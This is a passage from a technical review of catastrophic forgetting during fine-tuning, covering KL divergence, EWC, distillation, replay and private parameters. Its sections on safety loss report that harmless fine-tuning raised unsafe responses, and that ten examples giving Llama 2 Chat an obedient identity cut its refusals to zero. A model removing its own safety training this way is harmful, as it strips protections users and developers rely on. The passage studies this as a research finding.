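Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four new tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. For the mathematics problems, the researchers sampled up to 16 answers per problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, and kept a correct one for supervised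 training. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Forgetting in the language model was measured on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. The robot model was tested on opening and closing drawers.

A model that learns less of a new task often forgets less of its old ones. To account for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best old-task performance each method achieved at a given level of new-task performance. With reinforcement learning, the old skills stayed nearly constant as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same new-task performance only with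 substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks. In chemistry and tool use, the supervised models kept some of their old ability at first but lost it rapidly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

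### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after fine-tuning. For one prompt, the divergence is

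$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

and the researchers average it over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability.

Two models can be equally accurate and still differ in this measure. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, and the original model writes each of them half the time. If a fine-tuned model writes them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If another writes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51, although both fine-tuned models are always right.

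Finding a good predictor of forgetting takes many training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network for the search. The network first learned both to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct. The researchers then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In another, it was 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer of the right parity.

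When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results for both methods and both sets of labels fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models. They call the relation an "empirical forgetting law", which is a strong term given the weaker fit for language models.

The total change in the weights was a much worse predictor, with an R² of 0.34 in the small network. This fits the earlier finding that the distance the weights move means little without the direction. Weighting each change by its importance for the old data raised R² only to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activity gave 0.52 to 0.55. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gave 0.93, almost as high as the original version, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either version.

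### The answers or the algorithm

Reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting because of the algorithm itself or because of the answers it trains on. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the supervised method the best possible labels. For every picture, they computed the distribution closest to the original network's that gives only correct answers, and drew the labels from it. Suppose the original network, shown a picture of a 4, gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to various odd digits. The new distribution drops the odd digits, which are wrong, and scales up the rest to 0.625 for "4" and 0.375 for "8".

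Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a second test, a network trained with supervision on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network matched that network on both the old and the new task. The answers used for training therefore explain the difference in forgetting, at least in this small network.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. In an experiment on the chemistry questions, training only on the language model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed answers and also trained against wrong ones performed like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These results showed that learning from wrong answers was not the main reason for reinforcement learning's advantage.

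Keeping only a model's own correct answers removes the wrong ones and leaves the right ones in their original proportions, which is the same effect as the best possible labels. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't fully meet these conditions, and the theorem uses the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

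Reinforcement learning does not always forget less. *Retaining by Doing* describes a simplified model in which the supervised method forgets less if the original distribution has a single peak. With several peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning forgets less. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) identifies another weakness. If an old behaviour has become rare, a batch of the model's own answers may contain no examples of it, and training on that batch then does nothing to preserve it.

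### How this fits with overlap

In the one-step formula, the change in an old answer is proportional to both error and overlap. The KL divergence on the new task measures how far training has moved the model's answers on that task, so it mostly reflects the accumulated effect of the errors. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the old and new data the same within each experiment, which may be why one curve could fit the results without any measure of overlap.

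In the two-weight model, a large shift on a new task can be harmless if the gradients are at right angles, so the same curve cannot hold for every pair of domains. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in the small network, the steps that changed the new answers most also tended to point more in the direction that increased the loss on clothing. But they say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills, and they did not test the largest models.

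Still, the KL divergence has a practical advantage over overlap because measuring it requires no old data. A company could track it during fine-tuning and use it to compare versions of a model that do equally well on the new task.

### Mathematics after medical training

Shenfeld and colleagues studied one round of fine-tuning at a time. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on four datasets in turn: general instructions, grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They used LoRA, with one pass over each dataset, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows mathematics accuracy after training on each of the last three datasets.

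| Model | After mathematics | After medical questions | After reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4% | 15.0% | 24.6% |

Qwen3 lost 32.5 points in mathematics during the medical training, while its medical score rose by only 3.9 points, from 55.5% to 59.4%. LoRA had protected the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one. Freezing the original weights does not prevent forgetting if the model keeps using a correction that training on a later dataset has changed.

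The other two models lost less, and they regained most or all of the loss while training on reading comprehension. That dataset contains no mathematics course, so the medical training cannot have erased all of the lost skill. Over the whole sequence, backward transfer was −18.5 points for Qwen3, −1.7 for Qwen2.5 and +0.2 for Llama. The three models differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why Qwen3 did so much worse.

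### Losing safety training

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. Bach and colleagues gave their models 520 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether the responses were unsafe. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of Qwen2.5's responses and 3.2% of Llama's were judged unsafe. Averaged over the four stages of ordinary training, the shares were 36.7% and 44.2%. Qwen3 had the lowest average of the three, 16.6%, although it forgot the most mathematics, so the models that lose the most skill do not always lose the most safety behaviour.

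Bach and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The penalty reduced the share of unsafe responses only to 33.5% for Qwen2.5 and 43.6% for Llama, and the share for Qwen3 was slightly higher with it than without it. But after the medical training, Qwen2.5 scored 70.8% in mathematics with the penalty and 55.3% without it. Questions about medicine or arithmetic include few harmful requests, so keeping a model's answers to them unchanged may do little to preserve its refusals.

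Some training examples did much more damage than others. Bach and colleagues selected a fifth of 15,000 harmless instructions according to the size of the gradient each produced in the original model. Training on the fifth with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5's share of unsafe responses from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for a fifth with medium gradients. The large-gradient examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The chat model would have written more, so its error on them was large, and large errors produce large changes in the weights.

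Qwen3 scored 61.8% in mathematics at the end of the sequence when trained only on medium-gradient examples throughout, compared with 40.4% after ordinary training. Its average share of unsafe responses fell from 16.6% to 6.0%. But part of this protection came from learning less. The medical stage raised its medical score only from 54.7% to 55.1%.

### Size and pretraining

Researchers have disagreed for some years about whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues cite three papers from 2021 to 2024 for the view that they do. Bach and colleagues cite one of the same papers, a 2023 study by Yun Luo and others, as evidence that forgetting gets worse as models get larger.

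Recent tests on finished models show no clear benefit from size. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry training on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general skills, but none of the three reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of those skills. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. They found consistent differences between model families but no consistent effect of size.

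Thede and colleagues also show how much the choice of test affects how much forgetting a study finds. After training in the legal domain, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights gained 0.4% on a common benchmark of knowledge and 0.7% on one of instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

Size does help in more controlled experiments. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) pretrained small models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed level. The larger models forgot less. When the researchers kept the size at six million weights and pretrained for longer, forgetting increased. They explain both results by capacity. A language model can store roughly two to four bits of information per weight, and one that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

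These results are compatible. A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss, so Marek and colleagues' larger models had more unused capacity when fine-tuning began. A finished model with several billion weights probably already has enough unused capacity to learn a set of chemistry questions, and making it larger would not remove other causes of forgetting.

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage for reasons other than capacity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses a 2025 finding that forgetting increases with the length of pretraining. It argues that capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because a lower learning rate in fine-tuning partly prevents the increase. Marek and colleagues likewise found less forgetting with a low learning rate in fine-tuning, and with a high learning rate in pretraining. Earlier work had linked high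 learning rates in pretraining to flatter minima. By the curvature formula, the same movement of the weights does less damage if the old loss is flat around its minimum.

### Lost scores and lost knowledge

The fast relearning in the early experiments suggested that a network could retain knowledge it no longer used. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using a language model whose knowledge they controlled completely. They pretrained it on short biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

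Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model still knew the facts by briefly retraining copies of it on questions about half of the original people and testing them on the other half. The retraining couldn't teach the model where someone in the second half was born, so any correct answers had to come from knowledge it already had. Copies taken 150 steps into training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and copies taken at the end of that training scored 96%. The researchers call such a loss spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. Keeping the lower layers fixed while the model learned the new task raised its final accuracy on the old one from 11% to 44%.

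Safety behaviour can come back just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rate rose to about 99%. The first ten examples are very unlikely to have erased what the model learned from extensive safety training.

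Huang and colleagues' results on RTE also fit this picture. Without further training, they undid selected weight changes, favouring those that were large compared with the original weights. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 79.2% in mathematics and from zero to 59.8% in programming. Accuracy on RTE stayed at 89.7%, so the model had not needed the most harmful changes to learn the new task.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. In their main experiment, a small language model knew facts about two groups of people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate set. It then learned about new people whose answers all came from the second set. Training first made every answer in that set more likely, whatever the question, and recall of the first group's facts fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of these facts,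 the model still ranked the right answer above all others from the first set. As the model learned the individual new facts, this bias weakened and it recalled many of the old answers without seeing them again. But smaller changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and slowly caused a lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. While it learned facts about invented people, its recall of 422 older facts fell from 87% to 28%. Removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored recall to 77%, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Later in training, the same edit raised recall of the old facts from 38% to 70% but lowered recall of the new ones from 90% to 40%. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts did not recover with further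 training, though the edit still restored most of them.

Some forgetting is harder to reverse. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and traced much of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that never occur in the new data. Changing one optimiser setting for the output layer during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven setups that trained stably. Editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

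With enough training, the knowledge itself starts to disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. Well before 100 steps of English-only training, it stopped writing French. Its internal activity still differed between real and scrambled French sentences, and if French returned to the training data at this stage, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 steps, that internal difference began to fade and relearning became much less effective.

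Luo and colleagues attribute the two stages, loss of the behaviour and loss of the underlying knowledge, to different kinds of movement in the weights. The training loss consistently pushes the model away from the unwanted output, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Random differences between batches push in varying directions and partly cancel, so they move the weights only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to travel a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Dividing the learning rate by three should therefore make the behaviour take three times as many steps to disappear, and the underlying knowledge nine times as many.

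They confirmed this at three learning rates in a model trained first on an artificial grammar and then on the same grammar with half its rules deleted. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values could preserve the model's internal representation of the deleted rules, but the model stopped using those rules just as quickly as it did without the penalty.

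## Reducing forgetting within the shared weights

Several methods limit forgetting while still training all of a network's weights. They penalise changes to weights that are important for old domains, keep the network's outputs close to its earlier ones, mix old data into the new training, or restrict the direction of each update.

### Penalties on important weights

Penalising changes to all weights equally works badly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, showed this with handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Under a uniform penalty the network kept much of the first task but could not learn the second properly, because the penalty also restricted changes to weights that the first task hardly used.

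Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), holds each weight according to its importance for the old domain. After training on domain A has ended at the weights $w_A$, training on domain B minimises

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The second pulls each weight $i$ back towards its old value, like a spring with stiffness $F_i$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the old domain counts relative to the new one.

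$F_i$ comes from the Fisher information. EWC estimates it by squaring the derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to weight $i$, then averaging over A's examples. $F_i$ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the old answers. Near a minimum of A's loss, it equals the second derivative of that loss with respect to the weight, which is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. EWC's penalty is therefore the curvature formula for the damage to A, scaled by $\lambda$ and without the off-diagonal entries. The method needs A's data only once, to compute $F$, and afterwards needs only each weight's old value and its $F_i$.

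The full Hessian of a model with eight billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries, so some simplification is unavoidable. The two-weight model shows the effect of keeping only the diagonal. A's input is (1, 1), so both weights have an importance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B under the EWC penalty moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.5). A's output is then 0.75 instead of 1, and B's is 0.25 instead of 0. A penalty built from the full Hessian would lead to (0, 1), which gives the correct output for both A and B. That penalty is zero wherever the two weights add up to 1, so the second weight can rise to make up for a fall in the first. The EWC penalty doesn't allow for this because the diagonal entries contain no information about how one weight can compensate for another.

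On the shuffled digits, a network trained with EWC learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). With ordinary training, the total score across all ten stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, though its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. Private parameters may explain part of the improvement, because each layer also had its own biases and multipliers for every game.

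A further test suggested that the importance scores were too low for some weights. The researchers added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not have affected the output. This lowered the game score as much as noise that was smaller on the more important weights.

*Correlation of the importances of neural network weights* (2022) cites an exchange in which Ferenc Huszár published a note on EWC's penalties and the method's inventors replied that the penalty was "empirically valid". In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found much less forgetting with EWC on shuffled and rotated digits, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

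### Translating patents

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019) applied EWC to translation, a more practical problem. They trained models on hundreds of millions of words of general text, including news and subtitles, and then on a much smaller set of patent abstracts. They estimated each weight's importance from 500,000 general sentences, which took less than an hour on one graphics card. For comparison, they tried distillation, which keeps the model's outputs on the patent sentences close to those of the general model.

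The table shows translation quality on general text in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. For distillation and EWC, it shows the best score among settings where the model translated patents at least as well as it did after ordinary further training.

| Direction | Before patents | Ordinary further training | Distillation | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
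| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

EWC recovered 54% to 85% of the lost points, and it needed no domain label and no extra computation at translation time. But general translation still ended 3 to 15 points below its starting level after a single change of domain. BLEU also does not show what was lost. *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) proposes a measure that identifies individual words a model used correctly before adaptation but not afterwards.

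In large language models the compromise is less favourable. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used EWC while fine-tuning models with eight and nine billion weights on a series of tasks. With a penalty weak enough to leave new learning intact, a model lost on average about 10% of each task's score by the end of the series. With a penalty strong enough to prevent nearly all of that loss, it learned new tasks much less well than with ordinary fine-tuning. EWC also required 6.5 GB of storage for every task.

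Ning and colleagues attribute this partly to each weight's role in many unrelated concepts. They measured the effect on features, which are directions in the network's activity that usually respond to a single concept. Protecting the weights important for one task constrained the features of other tasks 91% to 96% as strongly as that task's own. Penalising changes in the features instead, as they propose, lowered this to between 43% and 61%. One version of their method needs no old data and stores only 197 KB per task. On one benchmark, however, its lead over EWC was no larger than the variation between runs, so protecting features instead of weights has not yet clearly solved the problem.

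### Keeping the old outputs

EWC estimates changes in the old outputs from changes in the weights, whereas *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) penalises changes in the outputs directly. The method is designed for cases where the old data are no longer available, so it measures those outputs on the new domain's inputs.

Suppose the phone app can already name road signs and the company wants to add flowers. It first runs every flower photograph through the old network and records the probabilities for the 43 signs. It then adds output units for the flowers and trains those alone for a while. Finally, it trains all the weights together, so that the new units name the flower and the sign units still give the recorded probabilities. The loss is

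$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded probability of sign $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the current one. The dashes mean that each probability is first raised to the power $1/T$ and all of them are then rescaled to add up to 1. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the smaller ones have more influence on the training.

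The recorded probabilities help because they tie the network to its old behaviour. They are useless as answers, since a daisy is not a stop sign to any degree. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly finds that, in language models, distillation works by anchoring the training and passes on little of the older model's knowledge.

Li and Hoiem started from networks that recognised objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places365), then trained them on a smaller dataset. The table gives accuracy on the old domain.

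| Old domain, then new | Original | Fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then similar objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Objects, then bird species | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Scenes, then bird species | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| Objects, then handwritten digits | 57.0% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

The method nearly matched joint training when the two domains were similar, and it usually learned the new domain slightly better than fine-tuning did. When the new domain was digits, it recovered only 2.8 of the 10 points lost. Joint training lost nothing, so the network had room for both domains, but its responses to pictures of digits contain very little information about how it responds to photographs of dogs.

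Drift also accumulates over longer sequences of tasks. Before each new task, Li and Hoiem re-recorded the responses for the old tasks from the current network, which had already drifted, and accuracy on the oldest tasks fell below that of joint training. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) notes that the method extends to any number of tasks by adding a distillation loss for each. That loss still compares the network with its immediate predecessor, so it does not correct earlier drift.

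Ordinary fine-tuning did much more damage to the old task in experiments with A-LTM, a nearly identical method from the same period, than in Li and Hoiem's experiments. A-LTM's developers concluded that a network cannot keep its old performance without the old data. Li and Hoiem answered that the A-LTM experiments had gone from small old datasets to large new ones, while in practice people usually add a small task to a well-trained network. This defence is reasonable, but it supports doing without the old data only in that case.

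Language models can make up for a lack of suitable inputs by generating text that resembles their own training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model, had the copy generate text from only the marker that opens a document, and penalised the model in training for diverging from the copy's predictions on that text. From that marker, a small Llama chat model produced the start of a medical trial report, an article on Cinderella and some Python code. The model then learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

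However, the penalty could not add capacity. In a model of six million weights trained on 100 billion tokens, every gain in Spanish still made the model somewhat worse at English. A model's own samples may also leave out a rare skill, as in reinforcement learning, and three benchmarks could easily fail to show that the skill was lost.

### Replay

Replay mixes examples from the old domains into the new training. If a fraction $p$ of the examples come from the old domain A, training minimises

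$$L(w) = (1-p)\,L_B(w) + p\,L_A(w)$$

This is joint training with the old data cut down to a small share. In the two-weight model, any share above zero eventually leads to (0, 1), where both answers are right. With $p = 0.01$, the first weight quickly falls almost to zero, which lowers A's output to about a half. The second weight then rises about a hundred times more slowly and restores it. A small share can therefore be enough if training runs for long enough, but stopping early would leave performance on the old domain impaired. If no weights suit both domains, the share determines the compromise between them.

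Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical when there are many tasks, because the stored data grow with each one. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues kept all the old text on disk, in experiments with up to 500 billion tokens. They worried instead about computation, since training on an old example takes time that could be used for a new one.

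For fine-tuning on a small dataset, very little old data may be needed. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on twelve kinds of text, and report that 1% of pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting. They fitted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning with the formula

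$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens and $N$ the number of weights. The other letters are constants for each domain. Replay thus has the same effect on forgetting as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger. For scientific papers $B$ is 544, so a 1% share corresponds to a model 6.4 times the size. With $\alpha = 0.74$, this cuts the middle term, the part of the damage that depends on size, to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, which are much less like the pretraining text, it falls to about 4%. By this formula, 1% removes most of the forgetting in these two domains but does not reduce it to zero.

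Continued pretraining involves far more new text and seems to need far more replay. In an early success, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) matched full retraining by combining replay with raising the learning rate again and then lowering it. Abbes and colleagues trained models on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. They found that making old text a quarter of each batch was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but increasing the share from a quarter to a half was not.

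The right share of old examples also changes during training. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each old example by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each new example by its loss minus the loss of a model already trained fully on the new domain. The higher-scoring half of all the candidates, old and new, goes into the batch. At the start nothing has been forgotten, so the batches contain no old examples. By the end, old examples made up 19% to 32% of the training.

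When a model with 12 billion weights learned legal text, this method raised its loss on general text by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a fixed share of 10% at the same legal performance. The method requires an extra model and extra scoring at every step, and some forgetting remained.

The choice of old examples to replay also affects forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) points out that uniform replay uses some of the available replay on examples the model still remembers. In an experiment with invented biographies, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that, for about the same amount of replayed text, storing biographies of many people reduced forgetting more than storing two biographies each for half of those people.

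Many companies fine-tune models whose pretraining data are secret, and the evidence on replaying other text instead is mixed. Thede and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in a Qwen model by replaying text from another developer's pretraining data. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, ordinary training on substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the text was new to the model, but penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text worked well.

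Replaying old data can improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general text made a model with eight billion weights 4.5% better at navigating websites and 2% better at answering questions in Basque.

### Updates in unused directions

Gradient projection removes from each update the part that would affect old domains. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss, and let the columns of $U$ be unit vectors at right angles to one another that together span the directions in which the old outputs are sensitive to the weights. The training program replaces $g$ with

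$$g' = g - U U^{\top} g$$

In the two-weight model, A's output depends only on the direction (1, 1). Removing the component along that direction from B's gradient makes the second weight rise as fast as the first falls, so training moves straight to (0, 1) and A's output stays at 1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory is a looser version, which computes gradients on a few stored examples and corrects an update only if it would increase their loss. In a deep network, the directions that affect earlier domains' outputs change as the weights move, so the protection is only approximate. Each domain also uses up some directions, and few may be left for learning after a long sequence or when domains need the same ones. In support of gradient methods, Abbes and colleagues found that encouraging the gradients of old and new text to agree, instead of blocking the conflicting part, made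 replay more effective with almost no extra overhead.

### Comparing the methods on long sequences

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these approaches on the same small language model, Qwen3 0.6B. The replay methods kept 2% of each task's data. O-LoRA, which trains each task in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks, represents the restricted updates. The paper's own method, also called FOREVER, schedules replay according to how far the weights have moved and adds a penalty on weight changes. Each cell gives the average final score, followed by the backward transfer.

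| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2, −12.6 | 36.0, −17.5 |
| EWC | 51.0, −10.3 | 44.8, −13.8 |
| O-LoRA | 59.4, −7.9 | 54.1, −12.4 |
| Simple replay | 65.8, −8.0 | 65.1, −11.4 |
| FOREVER | 72.9, −4.7 | 69.4, −5.0 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 |

Replay clearly outperforms the other methods, especially on the longer sequence, though it has the advantage of being the only one that can use old data. Even so, simple replay lost more than 11 points per task over 15 tasks, and the best method finished 8.4 points below joint training. Replay helps less when there is less forgetting to prevent. In the three-task experiments in *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026), replaying a constant share raised the average score of three larger models by only 0.5 to 0.7 points.

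In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer test, updating models on 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. EWC and learning without forgetting did not prevent enough forgetting, and their performance levelled off. Replay combined with a gradually falling learning rate nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. But when every month received an equal share of the training data, only 1% of the data were new by the hundredth month, and the model learned recent text poorly. Replaying old pages also made the model worse on Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly, so retaining old knowledge is not always useful.

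None of these methods guarantees that old behaviour stays unchanged. EWC lets any weight move if the change reduces the loss on the new domain enough, and learning without forgetting preserves the old outputs only on the inputs it trains with. Replay keeps the average loss on old examples low, but that average can stay the same when a model starts getting one question wrong and another right. A company that depends on a particular old answer would have to test for it again after every update.

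## Why freezing the shared weights and adding private ones prevents forgetting

Training that changes the weights a network uses for an old domain can change its answers on that domain. Private parameters avoid this because training them leaves all of those weights unchanged.

### The argument

Write the network's prediction for an input $x$ from domain $d$ as

$$f_d(x) = \Phi(x;\, w,\, \alpha_d)$$

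where $\Phi$ is the architecture, $w$ the shared weights and $\alpha_d$ the private parameters of domain $d$. Suppose the network has finished learning domain $d$, and $w$ is frozen. Training on each later domain $k$ then changes only $\alpha_k$, which doesn't appear in the formula for $f_d$. However many domains follow, $\Phi$ still receives the same $w$ and the same $\alpha_d$, so $f_d(x)$ stays the same for every $x$.

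Accuracy on domain $d$ therefore stays where it was when training on that domain ended, so forgetting and backward transfer are both exactly zero. This holds whether the new data resemble the old data or contradict them, and for any optimiser, learning rate or number of steps. The one-step formula gives the same result, because the shared weights don't change and the old output doesn't depend on the new private parameters.

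Catastrophic forgetting can't occur in a network whose weights stay fixed. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) used this argument in *Progressive Neural Networks* for networks that grow with each task, and Rebuffi and colleagues used it for their adapters. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) start from the same observation in *Supermasks in Superposition*.

The proof is short because it only requires the shared weights to stay fixed. Freezing does not enable them to absorb new data without losing the old, so forgetting returns if someone trains them again. Freezing also preserves the network's mistakes on earlier domains. In the invented phone-app table, training on house numbers raised accuracy on road signs from 0.80 to 0.90, and freezing would have prevented that gain along with the later loss. The proof does not show how well the network can learn a new domain with $w$ fixed,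 and it assumes that a domain label or a router picks the right $\alpha_d$ for each input.

### A private correction in the two-weight example

In the two-weight model, training on A ended at the weights (0.5, 0.5). Suppose we freeze these shared weights and give B a private correction that the model adds to them whenever the input comes from B. The correction starts at (0, 0). B's input is (1, 0), so gradient descent changes only the first number, and the correction ends at (−0.5, 0).

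| Weights in use | Output for A's input (should be 1) | Output for B's input (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights alone, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| With B's correction, (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Each domain gets the right answer with its own weights. Using B's correction on A's input gives 0.5, the same wrong answer as after ordinary sequential training, because the correction is the same change that sequential training made to the shared weights. That change would still harm A, but freezing the shared weights keeps it in B's private weights, which aren't used for A's inputs.

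Domain C has the same input as B, (1, 0), but the answer 1, so shared weights alone could never satisfy both B and C. A private correction of (0.5, 0) for C gives the right answer and leaves A and B untouched. If the company instead trains the shared weights on C, they move to (1, 0.5). A's output rises to 1.5 and B's to 0.5, and both are wrong. B's correction is still (−0.5, 0), but it was fitted to the old shared weights. Keeping the private parameters therefore helps only if the company also keeps the shared weights they were fitted to.

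### What else has to stay fixed

The proof holds only if $w$ and $\alpha_d$ together include everything that affects the network's answers on an old domain, but training programs often change things that few people would think of as weights.

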